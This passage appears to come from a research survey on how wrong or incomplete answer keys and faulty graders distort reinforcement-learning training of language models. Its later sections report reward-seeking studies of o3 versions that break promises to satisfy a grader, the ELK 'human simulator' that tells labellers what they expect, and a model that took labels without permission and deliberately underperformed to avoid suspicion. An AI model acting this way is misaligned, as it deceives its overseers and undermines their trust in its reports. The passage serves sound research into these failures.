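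A grade of zero can also discourage unlisted findings. Suppose an agent can investigate only one flaw per attempt. Three attempts find the listed flaw and earn 1 point each, while a fourth finds a real but unlisted flaw and earns 0. That score is below the group's average, so GRPO makes such attempts less likely even though there is no penalty. To avoid this, the developers would have to leave the fourth attempt out of the comparison.

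### Rewarding evidence that runs

Developers can also give points for findings that a program can verify. Deng and colleagues used this approach for Arbiter, which gets only 0.05 points for correctly rejecting a faulty program without evidence. To earn more, it has to write code that generates a test input:

| Result | Points |
|---|---|
| Correctly rejects the program | 0.05 |
| The code for the input runs | 0.05 |
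| The input follows the contest's rules | 0.10 |
| The input makes the program fail | 0.75 |
| Names the type of failure | 0.05 |

Arbiter also earns a bonus of 0.10 if it breaks a program that the official tests accepted, so it can earn more by proving the key wrong than by matching it. In one case, a solution had received full marks for a problem about cows playing a game. Arbiter found a loop whose running time grew with the square of the largest group of identical cows. It put all 200,000 cows in one group, so the solution needed 40 billion steps and exceeded the time limit.

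After training, Arbiter could break 63% of faulty programs, up from 41%. In an earlier trial, the researchers rewarded only the verdict. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, the model could do well by rejecting most of them. It almost stopped running tests, and its accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed between 56% and 58%.

This remedy requires a program that can check the results. Deng and colleagues needed a reference solution to do this, and experienced programmers wrote a program for each problem in their new benchmark to check that inputs were legal. According to the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), reliable checks of this kind are often unavailable for security flaws, so developers use labels instead. Rewarding a system only for finding flaws that cause crashes could also teach it to ignore other flaws, such as missing permission checks.

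Even when a crash is confirmed by running the program, scoring still depends on the answer key if the crash has to match a listed one. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training agents to reproduce known vulnerabilities. Complex C and C++ projects can have dozens of reachable crashes, but the agent gets credit only if both the type and the location of its crash match the original report. This rule is sensible for teaching an agent to reproduce a particular bug, but in a test of general bug finding it would give no credit for a new one.

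### Adjusting the penalty for confidence and coverage

To discourage guessing, Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the minimum confidence it should have to answer. If that minimum is t, a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. Using this penalty as k in the reporting rule gives a threshold of t. The penalty is 1 point when t is 50%, 3 when it is 75% (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3), and 9 when it is 90%.

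The penalty works as intended if the key is complete. If the key covers only 40% of the true findings and the target is 75%, reporting even a finding that is certain to be true lowers the expected score, because it has only a 40% chance of being listed. Developers can correct for this by lowering the penalty to ct/(1 − ct), where c is the share of true findings in the key and t is the target. Here the penalty becomes 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and reporting a finding raises the expected score if it is more than 75% likely to be true.

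Benchmark designers would have to estimate the coverage before setting the penalty, and one penalty can't suit every kind of flaw. Suppose k = 0.43. If the key lists 90% of the real flaws of some kind, reporting a suspected flaw of that kind raises the expected score only when it is more than 33% likely to be real. If the key lists 10% of them, reporting one never raises the expected score.

Another option is to have the system report every finding with a probability, and grade those probabilities. A common method takes the difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 for a match with the key and 0 otherwise, and deducts the square of that difference from the score. The system then scores best by stating the true chance of a match. If it is certain a finding is correct but the key lists only 40% of correct findings, it scores best by stating 40%. This is better than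 omitting the finding, but the system learns to understate its confidence, and readers have to sort through more findings.

### Learning from positive and unlabelled examples

If readers know the coverage, they can divide the stated 40% by 0.4 to get the correct probability of 100%. Charles Elkan and Keith Noto used the same idea in 2008 to train classifiers on incomplete labels. Their work belongs to positive-unlabelled learning, which treats listed items as true and the rest as unknown.

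Because an unlisted item may still be true, learning from such data requires assumptions, as *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) explains. Elkan and Noto made two, which *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying the Annotation Process* (2020) sets out. Every listed item must be true, and the listed items must be a random sample of all the true ones. Under these assumptions:

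chance of being true = chance of being listed / c

Suppose similar findings each have a 30% chance of being in the key, and the key covers 40% of the true ones. Each finding then has a 0.3/0.4, or 75%, chance of being true. Out of 100 such findings, 30 are listed, 45 are true but unlisted, and 25 are false. An unlisted finding therefore has a 45/70, or 64%, chance of being true. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes Elkan and Noto's method as training the classifier on two copies of each unlisted example, one labelled true and the other false. Here, the true copy would have a weight of 64% and the false copy 36%.

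Developers could use the same weights for grading. With k = 1, an unmatched finding of this kind would earn about 0.29 points (0.643 − 0.357) instead of losing 1. Since findings of this kind have a 30% chance of matching the key and earning 1 point, their expected grade would be 0.5, the same as with a complete key.

Kobayashi and colleagues adapted this approach for the corrected training in their X-ray experiment. It requires an estimate of the share of X-rays that really show the condition. In a test on fluid around the lungs with 20% of the findings deleted, the true share was 50%. With an estimate of 40%, the model found 69% of the cases, no better than with standard training. With an estimate of 60%, it found 81%, with slightly more false alarms than when the researchers used the true share.

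The assumption of random listing is harder to satisfy, because doctors don't omit findings at random the way the researchers deleted them in their experiment. In intensive care, for example, a doctor checking the position of a tube may not mention an enlarged heart. In the real data, X-rays with a reported enlarged heart differed systematically from those where the doctor had left it out, and the correction didn't help the model find more of the omitted cases.

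The same would happen with security flaws if auditors mostly list the familiar ones. If an unusual flaw is 90% likely to be real, but auditors list only 10% of real flaws of that type, its chance of being listed is 9%. Dividing that by an average coverage of 40% puts its chance of being real at 22.5% instead of 90%. Bekker and colleagues propose accounting for how people choose what to label, and found that allowing for a bias improved their classifiers even when they didn't know its exact form. For an answer key of security flaws, developers could estimate the coverage of each type of flaw separately by having experts re-audit some of the programs more thoroughly.

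## How training on a wrong key rewards predicting the key

Training on a wrong key can teach a system to give false answers, because on a question with one answer, the system earns the point only by giving the answer in the key. Training on an incomplete key can instead teach it to leave findings out.

Take the RuleArena Tax case in which the correct result is $703 owed, but the key has a refund of $387. Suppose a model attempts it eight times during training. Seven attempts follow the form and reach $703, while one forgets to enter zero and reaches the refund. GRPO, the training method that compares each grade with its group's average, then has seven zeros and a one to work with. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the advantages are:

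- the attempt that matches the key: (1 − 0.125) / 0.33 = +2.65
- each correct attempt: (0 − 0.125) / 0.33 = −0.38

Training makes the faulty calculation more likely and the correct ones less likely. With the right key, the signs would be reversed, so the faulty calculation would get −2.65 and each correct one +0.38.

The advantage of a match is largest when matches are rare. As they become more common, the penalty for the remaining correct attempts grows:

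| Attempts out of 8 that match the wrong key | Advantage of each match | Advantage of each correct attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

If none of the eight attempts matches the key, all eight grades are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A wrong key therefore does the most harm when its answer is a mistake the model sometimes makes. A model with a 10% chance of making that mistake on each attempt has a 57% chance of making it at least once in eight attempts. If the key has a typo in a 12-digit number, the chance of a match is practically zero.

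### Mistakes the model can find

Yang, Zhu and colleagues tested this difference in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026). They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 800 mathematics problems after replacing some of the keys with wrong answers. In one version, the wrong keys were strings the model was unlikely to produce, and in the other, they were wrong answers it had just given. The table shows the model's average score on six mathematics tests, which was 24.8% before training.

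| Share of wrong keys | Answers the model rarely gives | The model's own mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

Keys the model can't match still do some harm, because they leave fewer questions to learn from. Keys that were the model's own mistakes did more harm at every level, although the differences in the middle rows are small. The differences were larger on three tests outside mathematics. With half the keys wrong, the model scored 57.2% on those tests after training with unmatchable keys and 49.1% after training with its own mistakes. When 90% of the keys were its own mistakes, the model ended up worse at mathematics than before training.

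Even with half its keys wrong, the model learned a lot. Yang and colleagues found that early in training, its most common answer became more accurate even on the wrongly keyed questions, because methods it learned from the other questions also worked there. Later, progress on the wrongly keyed questions fell behind.

They used this pattern to repair the key during training. They replaced the key with the model's usual answer if that answer had been the usual one for a while and was becoming more common. When half the keys had been replaced with the model's own mistakes, this repair raised the average mathematics score from 35.5% to 41.9%. The repair depends on the model's usual answer being right, so it would also put a persistent mistake into the key.

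A model can learn annotators' habits as well as individual answers. Suppose annotators forget the keyword DISTINCT in a share s of the database queries that need it. On those questions, a model that always omits it matches the key on a share s, and one that always includes it matches on 1 − s. Always omitting it therefore scores higher only if annotators forget it more than half the time. A model that can tell which questions they get wrong scores higher than either. As with the reporting threshold, the grade depends on the chance of matching the key, whether or not the answer is correct.

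### The argument in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge"

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 Alignment Research Center report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu, makes a more general argument about systems that know more than the people who label their training data.

The main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It can predict what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions, and some of those actions might trick the camera. Its developers want to ask whether the diamond is really there, so they train a second part of the system, the "reporter", to answer questions. People watch the footage and supply the training answers.

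Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The "direct translator" puts into words what the system has inferred about the vault. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that as its answer. When people label the footage correctly, both reporters give the same answers. But if a thief has taken the diamond and tricked the camera, a person watching will answer that the diamond is there. Training then rewards the human simulator for matching that answer and penalizes the direct translator for answering that the diamond is gone.

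If people mislabel 50 of 10,000 examples in predictable ways, the direct translator scores 99.5% and the human simulator 100%. If the mistakes were random, the simulator could not predict them.

This argument is theoretical, and the 2021 report includes no experiment to test it. The report also doesn't treat labelling mistakes as the main difficulty. Even with perfect labels, the two reporters would get the same score, so training might still produce the human simulator if it is easier to learn.

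The direct translator may be easier to learn than the human simulator. The system has already worked out where the diamond is, so the direct translator only has to express it, while the human simulator needs a model of what people notice, what they know and how they go wrong. If truthful answers are easier to learn, Christiano and colleagues expect training to tolerate some labelling errors. For example, if 10,000 examples are enough to learn the direct translator, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 should be harmless. That is a demanding standard, since the ten test sets that Northcutt and colleagues checked had an average error rate of at least 3.3%, or 330 in 10,000.

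Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses cases where a human simulator, which predicts the labeller's answer, is much simpler and faster than a direct translator, which reports what the system knows. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict or depend more on the system's internal state. The Center objects that a human simulator could use that state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the footage, and so pass the test without revealing what the system knows.

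How hard it is for a model to learn an answer key's mistakes probably depends on the kind of mistake. A model can easily learn a rule like "leave out DISTINCT when counting", but it can reproduce a one-off copying error only by memorising the answer.

Christiano and colleagues also suggest ways to make labelling errors less harmful. Developers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is clearly better. They could train an AI critic to point out how the person might be wrong, and leave the example ungraded if the person is then unsure. They could also look for the few examples that most influence how the reporter behaves in confusing situations, and discard them or relabel them more carefully.

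#### Strong models with weak teachers

In December 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a strong model copies the mistakes of a weaker teacher. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2. GPT-4 did better than its teacher on language tasks. With a method that reinforced its confident answers, it came close to GPT-3.5's performance, though it still fell short of its full ability. A perfect imitation of the teacher would have done no better than the teacher, so GPT-4's answers partly reflected its earlier training.

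Both models are old, and the experiment used supervised training. Later work has mostly studied reinforcement learning, where a model can discover which answers earn points.

### When faulty grades reverse learning

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) calculates when faulty grading only slows learning and when it reverses it. The result depends on one number:

J = 1 − share of wrong answers accepted − share of right answers rejected

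If a grader accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones, a right answer has a 70% chance of earning the point and a wrong one has a 10% chance. The difference, J, is 0.6. When J is positive, training gradually replaces wrong answers with right ones, though more slowly than with a perfect grader. When J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial grading errors showed the same boundary at J = 0.

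J may be negative on a wrongly keyed question even when it is well above zero for the whole test, because right answers to that question earn nothing and one particular wrong answer always earns the point.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, concludes that the number of grading errors matters less than whether the model can find and repeat them. In one experiment it describes, researchers reversed the grades on 40% of the questions while training Qwen2.5-7B. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the grades were correct. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of the grades reversed.

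In another experiment, on simple arithmetic tasks, the grader wrongly gave credit to answers that included the word "python". The model learned the trick and got 0.6% of answers right, compared with 85.6% under a sound grader. When the trick worked only half the time, the model didn't adopt it.

### The dispute over "Spurious Rewards"

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* that a model could improve even with meaningless grades. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500 with random grades and 29.1 with correct ones. The study also trained the model on a key containing only supposedly wrong answers, and the model still came within 5% of its accuracy with a correct key. If this held generally, wrong keys would hardly matter for training.

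Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the supposedly wrong answers in a training set and found that many were right, including eight in a first sample of 20. Some problems had several valid answers, but the reference listed only one. In other cases, the checking software had missed an equivalent answer. These omissions and grading errors had made the training set look worse than it was.

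To clean the data, Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list all the valid answers to each problem. Software and a second model then compared the "wrong" answers with the list, and people checked samples of the results. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems whose keys were actually wrong. After training on these, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct keys. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format.

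The wrong keys in this experiment were the base model's own earlier mistakes, which the model matched easily. Its average grade during training was 149% higher than with correct keys. It was learning to repeat answers it already tended to give. It also became less likely than the untrained model to find a correct solution in several tries at a problem.

The damage grew with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were. Improved training methods didn't help much. Zhu and Kang tried five of them with half the keys wrong, and all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct keys.

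#### Mistakes that real annotators made

The same study also used real mistakes from the training set of BIRD, a text-to-SQL benchmark. Zhu and Kang's team checked 600 of its examples and corrected 372. They trained five models on the original and the corrected versions, and tested them on separate questions with a corrected key. Accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower after training on the original version.

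This is the best evidence here that ordinary human errors in a key make a trained model worse. The models ranged from 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, so the effect wasn't limited to small ones. But the scores don't show how much of the decline came from copying the annotators' mistakes and how much from correct queries that went unrewarded. Counting how often each trained model left out a needed DISTINCT, for example, would help separate the two.

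#### Why random grades seemed to help

Random grades can't teach a model which answers are right, so the gains in *Spurious Rewards* may have occurred because the model had already seen the test. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B managed 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues this and tests random grades, reversed grades and a key made from the model's most common wrong answers. On a new test that the model couldn't have seen, only correct grades gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that meaningless grades can switch a model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

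Others think memorisation doesn't fully explain the gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data not listed among Qwen2.5-Math's sources, and argues that random grades mainly change how varied the model's answers are. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different models, prompts and training settings. They note that the original study found small or negative gains for the Llama and OLMo2 models, although a later study found some gains outside the Qwen family.

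### Graders that reject right answers

A grader that rejects correct answers can distort training, even if it never rewards a false one. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 answers that a widely used checking program had marked wrong on a large set of mathematics problems. They counted an answer as correct only if two language models both accepted it, and by this standard 38.5% were right. People checked 200 of the answers the models had accepted and disagreed with one. The program most often rejected correct answers because the answer or the key contained ordinary language, and next most often because of differences in formatting and notation.

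The errors did the most harm early in training, when correct answers were rare. The checking program marked every attempt wrong on about half of the problems, but the reviewing models did so on only 35%. On the other 15%, the model had solved the problem at least once, but GRPO had nothing to learn from because every grade was zero.

Xu and colleagues then added a small language model, TinyV, to recheck the program's rejections. Models trained this way learned faster and scored up to 10% higher on a test whose answers are hard to check by rule. According to Gupta and Joshi, the average gain was about 2.6 points, and nobody reported how often TinyV accepted wrong answers.

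If a grader accepts one form of a right answer and rejects another, a model can also learn to use the accepted form. Gupta and Joshi describe models that switched to Chinese when the checker rejected answers in English, and others that added the formatting command a program checked for. These answers were still correct, so the models had learned about the grader without becoming less truthful. When the key is wrong, the same kind of learning leads to false answers.

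### Models that side with their grader

A model can copy common mistakes without knowing that a grader exists, but a more capable model might learn a general strategy of working out what its grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run, without safety training.

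If a model's developers and its grader want the same thing, its behaviour doesn't show which of them it is following. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other set, the preferences were the opposite. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

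| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Later versions also followed the grader more often on average across 14 tests of coding style, although the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. In these tests, the documents might describe users who prefer one kind of loop and a grader that prefers another. When the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, such as users and developers, the results changed comparatively little, so the later versions hadn't simply become more likely to act on whatever they read.

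In another experiment, the researchers compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that had learned to cheat on tests. The ordinary model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating one by 86.

None of these experiments used a wrong answer key, but one transcript comes close. A user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the request showed a grader that rewarded even ones. A late version of o3 decided to satisfy the grader instead of the user. The researchers picked this transcript as an example, so it doesn't show how common this behaviour is. The results also come from unreleased versions without safety training, so the o3 that OpenAI released may behave differently.

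Anthropic has reported similar behavior in its models. Højmark and colleagues cite its finding that early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 guessed what a grader might check and adjusted their answers. Anthropic also described a Claude Mythos model that obtained the correct labels without permission and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". These cases show that models can reason about how people will check their work, but they don't show that models give answers they believe to be false whenever the key is wrong.

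### Testing a finished model for conformity

Asking a model whether it would follow a wrong key isn't a reliable way to find out. When Højmark and colleagues showed GPT-5.5 a conflict between its users and a grader, it recognised the situation as a test and sided with the users.

A better way is to collect questions whose keys experts have corrected and see how often the model gives the old, wrong answer. The questions should look ordinary and not mention grading. Because a model can also reach the wrong answer through an ordinary mistake, evaluators should compare its results with those of similar models, or write new questions that invite the same mistake but have never appeared in a benchmark. If the model repeats the wrong answer only on the published questions, it has probably memorised the key. If it makes the same mistake on new ones, it may have learned the annotators' habit or may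 misunderstand the subject.

The Skywork reward model agrees with wrong labels unusually often, which is the clearest sign so far of a released model conforming to the key. The cause is still unknown.

#### Word meanings with corrected labels

A test of word meanings gave the opposite result. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) studied a benchmark in which a system reads a sentence and picks the right dictionary sense of a marked word. In one sentence, "the past week" was labeled as seven days starting on a Sunday, although it meant any seven days in a row. Professional lexicographers reviewed 363 suspicious items, working independently and without seeing which sense was the old label. They corrected 211 labels where at least two of the three reviewers had chosen the same new sense.

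The researchers then rescored saved answers from several systems. An item in the middle column of this table went from wrong to right, and an item in the last column went from right to wrong:

| System | Gave the corrected answer | Gave the old, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 190 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 177 | 17 |
| ConSeC | 113 | 79 |
| BEM | 95 | 79 |

On these items, GPT-5.5 nearly always gave the answer the lexicographers later chose, even though it lost the point under the old key. It agreed with them so often partly because they reviewed an item only if at least six of eight GPT-5.5 variants had disputed its label, which left GPT-5.5 little chance of matching the wrong labels.

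Claude Fable 5 is a fairer test because it came out after the researchers had chosen the items. It repeated 17 of the 211 wrong labels, or 8%. Another Anthropic model supplied 18 of its answers after Fable 5's safety filter had blocked the questions. Even the 8% may be too low, because strong models often agree, so choosing items that GPT-5.5 disputed also favours items that Fable 5 would dispute.

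ConSeC and BEM are older, specialised systems trained on SemCor, a large collection of human-labelled text. Each repeated 79 of the wrong labels, or 37%. To test whether SemCor's labelling errors had held such systems back, Philippov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 relabel all 226,036 of its examples, then retrained ConSeC, BEM and a third system, changing nothing else. All three improved by several points on test sets that the relabelling hadn't touched, closing about half of their gap with the best language models. The old training labels had therefore caused some of their mistakes.

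We don't know whether GPT-5.5 or Fable 5 trained on the faulty test labels, so we can't tell from their results how often they would still answer correctly after training on a wrong key. To test that, researchers could train one copy of a model on the old labels and another on the corrected labels, then compare how often each copy repeats the annotators' mistakes in new sentences. They would need to find the wrong labels by checking a random sample, so that no model's answers affect which mistakes are in the test.
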